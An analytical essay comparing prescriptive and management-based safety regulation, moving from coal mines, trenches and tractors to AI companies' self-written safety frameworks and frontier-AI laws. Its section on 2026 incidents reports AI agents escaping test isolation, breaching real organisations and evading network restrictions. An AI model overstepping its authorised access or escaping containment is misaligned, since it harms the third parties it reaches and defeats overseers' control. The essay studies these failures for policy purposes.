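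Mark's own evidence is the most useful, because he read the reports on individual deaths. He sorted 55 fatal roof falls at larger mines in 1968 by cause. In 32 of them, somebody had blatantly broken a well-known safety principle, usually by working under an unsupported roof. The victims included foremen and a Utah miner with 40 years' experience. In the other 23, the available technology had failed, for instance because the bolts were too short for the rock. Larger mines had 54 fatal roof falls in 1975 and 1976 combined, and only 35 percent involved blatant violations. The underground workforce had grown by almost half since 1968, so a miner's risk of dying in a roof fall caused by a blatant violation had fallen by roughly four-fifths, while the risk from failed technology had fallen by about half.

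The theory of neglected hazards predicts this. The Bureau of Mines had published the principles years earlier as a voluntary code, and in 1960 the magazine Coal Age wrote of them, "All that is necessary is to do it." The Act did not displace sound judgment about roofs, because many experienced miners had thought they could take the risk.

The roof-control plan was only partly prescriptive, however. Each mine proposed supports to suit its own rock, which makes the plan closer to management-based regulation. But once the Bureau had approved a plan, inspectors could enforce its bolt spacing in feet and inches. The 1952 law had required only adequate support, while the 1969 law required the mine and the Bureau to settle in advance what was adequate at that mine.

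### Whether more inspection still helps

Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, are the best-known sceptics. They criticised Lewis-Beck and Alford for attributing changes in the trend to the law without measuring enforcement. Using quarterly records from underground coal mines between 1983 and 1997, they tested whether a mine had fewer injuries when inspectors issued more fines and closure orders at other mines in its district. Looking at other mines avoids the problem that accidents bring inspectors, which can make the most inspected mines look the most dangerous.

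Only one of more than 200 versions of the analysis was favourable to MSHA. Even in that version, preventing one injury took 3,584 extra inspections, which cost more than twice the estimated value of preventing that injury.

This is a test of extra inspections at mines that already got at least four a year. It is very weak evidence of what would happen if the government repealed the rules or stopped inspecting. Earlier studies, from a time when there was more neglect to correct, found larger effects. Boden (1985), in *Government regulation of occupational safety*, looked at 535 mines in 1973–75 and estimated that 25 percent more inspections would have reduced fatal accidents by 13 percent.

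Kniesner and Leeth's measure also mostly captured minor harm, since deaths made up fewer than one in 200 of the injuries they counted. Injury counts also depend on reporting. Between 1986 and 1988, MSHA's injury rate for coal rose by more than half while its death rate fell by about a third, which is hard to explain unless mines had started reporting more of their injuries.

### Upper Big Branch

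On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal investigators concluded that a small methane ignition had set off coal dust that the company had let build up through the mine. Mines were required to spread crushed rock over coal dust to prevent such explosions, a precaution that was already decades old.

Inspectors had issued about 500 citations and orders there in 2009 and had stopped work in parts of the mine almost 50 times. Staff on the surface warned those underground when inspectors arrived. The company recorded some hazards in an internal book for its managers but left them out of the official book the law required. This was a very bad case of box-ticking under detailed rules, and it supports the paper-only claim. But the people at the mine knew about the hazards well enough to write them down, so the rules had not stopped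 them from thinking about coal dust.

The fines were small. According to MSHA, penalties across the coal industry totaled $99.6 million in the 2009 fiscal year, an average of about $945 per citation. The total came to about nine cents per ton produced, when a ton sold for a little over $30. Operators could also delay a fine by contesting it, and the backlog of contested cases was long. Since 1977 the law had allowed much harsher treatment of mines with a pattern of serious violations, but MSHA did not put any mine fully under that sanction until 2011.

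So citations had become a cost of business at this mine. It is less clear whether that was true elsewhere, because most mines with small fines had no explosion. According to a summary, the 1977 paper *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* found that inspections had lowered deaths and injuries but that fines had a negligible effect. Kniesner and Leeth suggest a possible reason, which is that 95 percent of citations between 1983 and 1997 carried an initial fine below $447, whereas an order to withdraw miners stopped production.

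Fines went up after disasters in 2006. The average coal penalty rose from about $225 per citation in 2001–05 to $1,100 in 2011–15, and the death rate halved between the two periods. MSHA also began surprise inspections at the worst mines in 2010, and the mix of mines changed, so the decline can't be attributed to fines alone.

Mine managers do respond to fear of larger losses. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that in the second year after a disaster, mines in the same state had accident rates 18 to 80 percent lower and productivity 11 percent lower. Managers evidently knew how to run safer mines and had been choosing not to, though by the paper's estimates the lost output cost about two and a half times the value of preventing the injuries.

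### Queensland after Moura

An explosion in August 1994 killed 11 men at the Moura No. 2 mine in Queensland, Australia. It was the state's fourth coal-mine explosion in 22 years to kill ten or more. Queensland then moved away from its prescriptive law. A 1999 Act required each mine to write and follow its own safety-management system, with a plan for each major hazard, such as gas or spontaneous fire. The state kept some fixed limits, including on methane.

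In the 25 years after Moura, no explosion in the state killed ten or more miners. At the earlier rate of about one every six years, the chance of such a gap would have been around 2 percent, so something had probably improved. Gas drainage and monitoring improved over the same period, and the new law may have encouraged both.

The paperwork problem persisted. The Australian researchers Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair studied mining companies that ran systems of this kind and found that a well-designed system from head office could turn into a ritual at sites where workers and local managers distrusted the company. In a state-commissioned review, the engineer Sean Brady counted 47 deaths in Queensland's mines and quarries between 2000 and 2019, many of them in ordinary accidents that basic controls, training or supervision would have prevented. In May 2020 a methane ignition badly burned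 five men at the Grosvenor mine, where gas levels had repeatedly exceeded the limit in the weeks before.

Queensland's plans may have worked better against explosions than against vehicle accidents and falling rock, perhaps because gas behaves differently in each mine and a plan written for that mine can allow for it.

### Trenches, tractors and cars

A cubic yard of soil can weigh more than a ton, and a worker under a collapsed trench wall often dies within minutes. OSHA's revised 1989 standard requires employers to slope the sides of any trench 5 feet deep or more, brace them or put the crew inside a steel box, unless the trench is in solid rock. Anthony Suruda and colleagues (2002) compared cave-in deaths in 47 states before and after the revision. The death rate roughly halved, a much bigger fall than for other causes of death in construction. A general improvement in building sites would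 have lowered those death rates too. OSHA had also been singling out trenches for inspection, so the study measures the combined effect of the rule and its enforcement.

Enforcement probably matters a good deal. Under the same standard, trench deaths rose to 39 in 2022 and fell to 15 in 2023, after OSHA announced a crackdown, though numbers that small can also swing by chance.

Sweden's tractor rules are a clearer example. When a tractor rolls over, the driver has no time to use any skill. Sweden required a protective frame on new tractors from 1959 and later extended the rule to old ones. Rollover deaths fell from more than ten a year per 100,000 tractors in the late 1950s to fewer than one by 1990. Farmers came to own more tractors and used each one less, which explains some of the fall but not a tenfold one. In the United States, manufacturers agreed to fit frames as standard only in the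 mid-1980s, owners of older tractors did not have to add them, and rollovers remained a leading cause of death on farms.

The best-known objection to this kind of evidence concerns car standards. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the early American standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully and more pedestrians died. Later work has mostly found that this effect cancels only part of the benefit. The federal road-safety agency estimated in 2015 that safety technologies, most of them covered by its standards, had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, with seat belts accounting for more than half. The effect of seat belts is easier to isolate than most, since researchers can compare belted and unbelted people in the same crash.

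Many of these standards set a test that the car must pass and leave the design to the manufacturer. Compliance is still easy to check, because a laboratory can test the car before anyone buys it.

### Britain after 1974

The main evidence on the other side comes from Britain. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry, reported that the country had too much safety law, that the law was too detailed, and that it encouraged people to think safety was the inspectors' job. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 replaced this approach with general duties to do what was reasonably practicable. That year, 651 employees died in accidents at work. In recent years the toll has been below 150, even with the self-employed included.

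This fall refutes the strong claim that only detailed rules save lives, but it does not show that loosening the rules caused the fall. Britain's mines, steelworks and shipyards employed far fewer people by the 1990s. The 1974 Act also created a single inspectorate with the power to stop dangerous work, and it protected millions of people whom the old laws had not covered. Parliament kept the old rules in force until regulators replaced them, so employers still had to fence dangerous machinery under the Factories Act 1961 well into the 1990s. British factories therefore had both general duties and detailed rules for most of two decades. The comparison of offshore regimes had much the same problem.

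### Enforcement and American mine rules in 2026

Reviews of enforcement support strict enforcement more clearly than any particular form of rule. Emile Tompa and colleagues concluded in a 2016 review that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to a penalty but seem to do little otherwise. That fits the evidence from California, where inspectors could fine firms for small breaches and randomly assigned inspections reduced injuries. Matthew Johnson (2020) estimated that one OSHA press release about a heavy fine improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have.

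American mining had 33 deaths in 2025, up from 28 in 2024, according to North American Mining's *MSHA reported 33 fatalities in 2025* (2026). Eight of the 2025 deaths were in coal. Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026) reports that the injury rate fell to its lowest in ten years. A rise of five deaths could easily be due to chance, so neither figure is much evidence about recent policy.

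In July 2025 the Department of Labor proposed ending the power of MSHA's district managers to require extra measures, such as longer roof bolts, in a mine's roof-control and ventilation plans. Mines would still have to write the plans. But oversight could come to resemble that of Norwegian coastal shipping, where regulators did not control what went into a company's safety system and ended up auditing whether one existed.

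### Hazards that suit detailed rules

People understood the dangers of unsupported mine roofs, unbraced trenches and tractors without rollover frames long before the law addressed them. These hazards change little from year to year, and each has a physical remedy that an inspector can check for in a minute. Firms neglected them because the remedies required money or time, or because workers who had taken the risk for years had come to no harm.

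Detailed rules worked less well the less a hazard fit this description. In 1972 the Bureau required protective canopies on underground machines, and its analysis suggested they could have prevented 38 percent of recent deaths from falling roof and walls. Operators came to accept the canopies in high tunnels, but in low ones they blocked the driver's view and hit the roof. Regulators postponed the deadline three times and finally exempted tunnels less than 42 inches high. The requirement was sound in principle, but the Bureau's single timetable did not suit every coal seam.

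Compliance could not have prevented large roof collapses where the bolts of 1968 were too weak to hold up the rock, and Mark attributes the later progress mainly to better technology. A rule that made the 1968 bolt the standard could have delayed that progress, whereas the roof-control plans could change as bolts improved.

Black lung comes from breathing coal dust, and miners can't see the damage as it happens. The 1969 Act limited the dust, and the disease became much rarer. In the early 1970s it affected about a third of miners with more than 25 years underground, according to *A Scourge Returns*, and by the 1990s it seemed to be disappearing. Severe cases then came back. One reason is that miners in thinner seams cut through more rock, which releases silica, a dust more harmful than coal dust. MSHA adopted a stricter silica limit in 2024, but it postponed enforcement in coal mines in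 2025, and a federal appeals court put the deadline on hold. The 1969 limit had worked for a generation before the hazard changed, and regulators then took about two decades to respond.

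## How AI companies have fared under safety policies they wrote themselves

Frontier AI changes every few months, much faster than the dust hazard in American coal mines, and its developers wrote the first detailed safety rules for it themselves. Their experience is the nearest existing test of how such rules work on this technology. The companies understood the hazard as well as anyone, could amend a bad rule whenever they liked, and at first answered to no inspector. If the rules still got in the way of safety, that would support critics of detailed rules. The case for having someone else write them would be stronger if the companies dropped the rules when they became expensive.

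A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. When a company releases a new model, it publishes a system card that reports the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards in place, which makes the card part of the record of what the company did under its framework.

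Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic has revised its policy more openly than most, so its record is the easiest to follow.

### Three days late

The 2023 policy was fairly prescriptive. It required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. For more dangerous models, it listed security measures such as an inventory of every software component and central storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). A model would reach the policy's threshold for autonomy if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours.

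A year later the company reviewed its own compliance. In the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps of the policy, it lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It says the extra days allowed better tests.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it thought were stronger, without first updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
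- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model to do its best, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy mentioned, which was meant to allow for a sixfold scaling-up of the model.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. It extended the testing interval to six months and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

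The late tests support critics of detailed rules, because meeting the deadline would have meant worse tests. Leaving out the techniques, however, went against the rule's purpose as well as its wording, because testers who don't let a model do its best may conclude that it lacks an ability it has. An Anthropic researcher who worked on the policy later said that the company had significantly underestimated what its models could do, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter. That defence will become weaker as models become more capable. A more flexible deadline deals with the late tests but not the missing techniques, which needed a stricter requirement or a more careful check.

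The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy moved from fixed measures towards stated goals. Under its security standard, the company had to show that model weights were well protected against most attackers, and the standard specified which kinds of attacker this covered. Anthropic still published a long list of planned measures, but called it non-binding. Critics complained that the company could now interpret its own thresholds, while others thought the new text was clearer about what the security had to achieve.

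| | 2023 (version 1.0) | 2024 (version 2.0) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | A published risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| Threshold for autonomous work | Success on half of a set of expert tasks | Doing a junior Anthropic researcher's job, or greatly speeding up AI progress | Fitting two years of AI progress into one |
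| Security | A list of measures | Protection against most attackers | Keep current protections, and recommend stronger ones to the whole industry |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, unless a rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | No commitment to pause |

### What the rules achieved

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, that its policy required for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. It was not sure that any model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer make a good case that none had. That month it also narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. This made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, although defending the model weights against its most skilled staff may have been unrealistic in the time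 it had.

Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite. He had helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He thinks the policy made the company much better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Blocking them required work from researchers, engineers, customer-service staff and partners that sell access to the models, many of whom had other priorities. A written public goal gave them all the same target, and an official responsible for the policy kept asking about it. Karnofsky doubts this would have happened otherwise.

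The paperwork seems to have helped too. Anthropic wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the new standard, and Karnofsky says that collecting the information showed the company where its safeguards were weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next edition. This is close to how Lord Cullen wanted oil companies to use safety cases. It is evidence against the view that documentation always displaces thought, though it comes from someone who helped write the report.

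### What Karnofsky says was distorting safety work

Karnofsky objects mainly to the old policy's safeguards for models more capable than today's, known as ASL-4 and ASL-5. People understood these to require protecting model weights from theft by state-backed attackers, and perhaps stopping those attackers from jailbreaking the models. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky believes no company could build such protection that fast without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it nearly as much.

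He says this harmed both planning and risk assessment. In planning, staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste their effort or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. In risk assessment, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to stop or slow down unilaterally, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't, or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

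Suppose a company's experts think there is a 40 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means more monitoring, they can say the model has crossed it and lose little if they are wrong. If crossing it means stopping for two years, people will tend to resolve every doubt about the tests in favour of saying it hasn't. English hospital managers had a similar incentive to record waiting times in their own favour.

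His second complaint is about ASL-3 security, which was already in place. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal a file as large as a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against other threats. He is also unsure whether making models very hard to jailbreak on a few subjects was better than making them fairly hard to jailbreak on many. Both are examples of the displacement claim, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict them.

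The two complaints support different conclusions about detail. The ASL-3 measures were specific, and they improved safety while narrowing people's attention. By Karnofsky's account, the ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements did more damage, yet they had little detail. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the rewrite that it had left the later levels "largely undefined". The worst distortion therefore came from a vague requirement with a drastic penalty, and making it less detailed would not have helped. Karnofsky's remedy is to set ambitious but achievable goals, which concerns how hard a rule is to meet rather than how precisely it is written.

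Anthropic adds that the tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology knowledge tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that newer models are available by the time they finish. The problem had already arisen with the threshold for replacing a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the junior-researcher threshold and kept only the higher one.

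### Whether the dropped rules were the ones that bound

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against state-level theft of model weights has become a recommendation for the industry. The policy no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In place of the old commitments, the policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of goals that the company will grade itself on, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally.

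Critics reply that Anthropic kept the rules it was already following and dropped the one that would have required a sacrifice. They regard that rule, the promise to stop, as the point of the policy. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. These critics think the pressure Karnofsky describes shows that the rule was starting to work, since a rule that nobody wants to evade probably isn't restraining anyone.

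Karnofsky answers that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies, and that METR's original proposal advised companies to include an escape clause in case their rivals rushed ahead. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow clause for an extreme emergency, and Williams and Freund note that the second version widened it. Karnofsky also says the company could not change the rules at will, since the revision took about a year of effort. But he does not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Here he concedes the critics' central point about voluntary rules, though his view also implies that dropping the promise changed little.

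Williams and Freund are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but the views they give are their own. At first they disliked the rewrite, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They thought that breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused an outcry, and that a report admitting to high risk and justifying going ahead will not cause the same reaction. They came to prefer the new version because the alternatives looked worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind if it had to pause, or it could have invoked the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from its models.

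They also found many measures that Anthropic could easily have kept or added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain capability. They point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Their main remaining worry, which they call "grading its own homework", is that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

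Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The first revision clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. The second let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, ask for outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The third changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The fourth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. This speed is an advantage of self-written rules, since mine regulators were far slower to respond to silica, but it also means that outsiders have to read each new version to find out what the company has promised.

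### Other companies' frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI scored 16, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most of them could do much better by adopting practices that others already use. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since rewritten.

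Vague wording accounts for many of the low marks. Most companies say they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate". None scored as much as 25 percent on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 did not mention internal audit of their AI risk management.

Some companies weakened their promises over time. In February 2025 xAI said that outside testers would examine its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said only that it "may" notify them, and it had dropped the commitment to outside testing. A draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds, which its Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published a month later, left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress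 with a "substantial" acceleration over historical rates, and stopped naming the councils that would review its decisions. Stelling and colleagues say that without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether companies make such changes because they have learned something or because they are retreating from their commitments. They contrast these changes with Anthropic's rewrite, which came with a long public explanation.

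Pressure on the AI companies pushed them towards less detailed safety policies. This fits poorly with the idea that firms are overloaded with precise rules unless someone else loosens them, although these companies could loosen their own.

The ratings have the same weakness as any audit based on documents, because Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written frameworks and not their conduct. They warn that a company with good habits and a short policy may score badly. A company could also raise its score by writing more, which would be box-ticking. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that readers can disagree.

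### The incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 showed more clearly how the companies operated in practice. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported in July. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its network access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

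The rules only partly covered these failures. Frameworks deal mainly with what a company must do before it trains or releases a more dangerous model, and these failures happened during testing and training. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had also removed its references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as an ability under assessment. But OpenAI's framework had thresholds for hacking ability and its agents also got out, so the lack of a cyber category cannot be the main explanation.

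The safeguard that failed was an ordinary one. Anyone who tests whether a model can attack computers needs an environment with no route to real ones. Both companies meant to have this, but in both cases the environment did not match its description. The effect was much like that of a false scaffold report, although a wrong setting can be an honest mistake. A short prescriptive rule might well have helped. It could require that, before each such test, someone who did not build the environment try to reach the outside world from inside it and record what happened. The hazard is known, the check takes fairly little work, and a firm in a hurry is likely to skip it. Detailed rules did best in mines and trenches under the same conditions. The September incident shows the limits of such a check, because an agent that looks for ways out may find one that the checklist doesn't cover.

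### When companies stopped work

AI companies also used their own judgment to stop work several times in 2026. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, six months after it gave up its commitment to pause. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

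These decisions are evidence that a company can hold back without a rule forcing it to, even when that means shelving a flagship model, which is expensive. But most of them followed embarrassing incidents that had drawn press and political attention, and the pauses in training lasted weeks, not the years that Karnofsky feared. They also don't show how often companies decided to go ahead despite doubts, because journalists find out when a company shelves a model, but usually nobody outside learns that it accepted a doubtful test result.

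A written threshold mattered in one case. In August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release with the most dangerous abilities restricted. From Karnofsky's account, one would expect a company to avoid such a declaration. OpenAI may have found it easier to make because it led to tighter controls and a restricted release, not a halt. A sceptic would say the threshold is a weak barrier if a company can begin releasing a model two days after declaring that the model has reached it.

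Nearly everything known about these policies comes from the companies themselves. Only about five of the 12 companies that published frameworks build leading models, and all of them face the same race, so there is no comparison group. The companies also have an interest in looser rules, so their complaints about strict ones deserve the same caution as factory managers' complaints about fines. Their admissions of late tests and of pressure to find models safe are more believable because they make the companies look bad. Researchers could test Karnofsky's claim about that pressure by asking outside experts to judge a sample of borderline test results, without knowing how a positive finding would affect the company, and comparing their verdicts with the company's own.

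## Whether detailed legal rules would make frontier AI safety a paper exercise

AI companies can drop the rules they write for themselves, so many people want to put the rules into law. The laws passed by late 2026 mostly require a company to write down how it will manage catastrophic risks and then follow its own document. Hardly any prescribe a specific safety measure.

### How detailed the law is

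California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on budgets, describes the law's requirements as mostly about public reporting (LAO 2026). Every year, large developers must publish a safety framework that covers who is responsible for safety, how the company identifies and reduces major risks, and how its methods compare with recognised standards. Developers must also report serious incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but no official has to approve the framework first.

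Most other governments have taken a similar approach, according to AEI and Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new requirements.

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Frameworks, incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed | Frameworks, incident reports, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
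| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | Testing of models, reduction of the largest risks, incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| Bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act | Not law | They vary, but include audits, tests before release and ways to shut models down |

The EU places broad duties on AI companies, and a voluntary code of practice adds detail. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework, report to the European Commission on each of its most capable models and, with some exceptions, let outside evaluators test them. Signing is the simplest way to show compliance, so the code works a little like England's guidance on fire safety in buildings. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

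These are management-based rules, so their closest precedents are the rules for meat plants, Norwegian coastal shipping and Queensland's mines. Whether they become a paper exercise depends a lot on whether anyone outside the firm judges what is in its plan. American officials approved each coal mine's roof-control plan, while Norwegian shipping regulators mostly checked that a company had a safety system. SB 53 is closer to the Norwegian approach.

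SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company risks a fine if it promises tests every three months and runs them late, but it can hardly break a promise to test "as appropriate." Anthropic's three-day delay under its first policy could have exposed it to a fine under SB 53, and a sensible lawyer would have told it to leave out the deadline. Many frameworks were vague before any law required them, so the law is not the only cause. But if the state set a minimum testing interval, companies could not escape it by promising less, so a more detailed rule could reduce empty paperwork here.

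California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Lawfare reports that he thought it was out of step with the pace of technological change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, "very light-touch". According to FPF's *California’s SB 53*, legislators removed the attorney general's power to make rules under that bill, so an agency can recommend updates but only the legislature can make them.

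Newsom has since moved towards the kind of law he vetoed. On 18 November 2026 his administration published recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all frontier companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December.

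### Principles first or rules first

Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and make the requirements more specific as good practice emerges. They base this on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that these companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

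Most of these assumptions still look right. The weakest is that judging a company's practices is easier than writing rules. QinetiQ endorsed the Nimrod's safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports, and the regulator at Montara approved sound methods but barely checked whether the company used them. England's building regulator took months to judge whether designs for tall buildings were safe. Judging is much easier than writing rules if the regulator only checks that a document looks complete, but that is box-ticking.

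Schuett and colleagues want principles to come with close oversight, many more expert regulators and perhaps officials who work permanently in the companies' offices. Governments have so far adopted the flexibility of principles faster than the oversight. California's SB 53 doesn't include even the broad principle, because a company can comply while openly accepting a high risk. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The state later amended the Act to follow SB 53 more closely.

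For them to prefer detailed rules, policymakers would have to be able to write down adequate safety measures, people outside the companies would have to be about as good as the companies at improving those measures, and legal certainty would have to be an important aim. They did not think frontier AI met these conditions in 2024, though they allowed that some requirements could already be specific. A rule requiring a company to check that its test environment is isolated before testing a model's hacking ability probably meets the first two conditions now.

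Every rule also has to define what it covers, and a precise definition can become outdated before the rule takes effect. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, almost certainly fell below that threshold and still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The threshold is also hard to apply, because someone must decide whether to count the computing used to generate training data or a training run that failed and had to restart. Companies would have a reason to count in whatever way kept them below the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit the calculations, which would not improve safety.

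Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on research or computing. An accountant can check spending more easily, and the rules would also cover conduct that has little to do with any one model, such as protection against sabotage by staff. California's proposed cap could have the same problem as the compute threshold. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the cap but warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabeling their work.

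Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, so their methods could improve faster than a statute. But the companies would choose who checked them, as English builders once could. Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom would work only if the government were willing to bar a certifier that had become too lenient.

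Advocates of binding standards think companies have had long enough to set their own. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wants federal agencies to be able to turn the industry's best practices into minimum requirements. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the subject, likes that under California's plan a company would have to prove it was complying. If it could not, a court could stop it developing models until it did.

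Mandatory approval before each release would create practical problems. Suppose a company releases six models a year. If a regulator takes 12 weeks to approve each one, which is the English building regulator's target, an average of about 1.4 models will be waiting at any time. At 36 weeks, the building regulator's average in July 2025, about four will be waiting, and some will be out of date before anyone uses them. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so officials would also have to decide which updates needed a new approval. They would probably ask the company to declare on a form that an update was minor, and companies could easily treat that form as a box to tick. A short list of tests that evaluators can repeat in a few days would avoid most of these problems.

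Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before committing to detailed rules. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. They describe the law as a first step and accept that California will need better ways of evaluating AI and fuller incident reports. But the approach only works if the state can check the companies' claims, and at the moment most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

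### How frontier AI compares with earlier hazards

Detailed rules did best on hazards that stayed the same for decades, such as an unbraced trench. Frontier AI changes every few months, which is a strong reason not to write most technical measures into a statute. But some hazards around AI are stable, such as the theft of a model's weights or a hacking test that can reach real targets, and rules about these could last for years.

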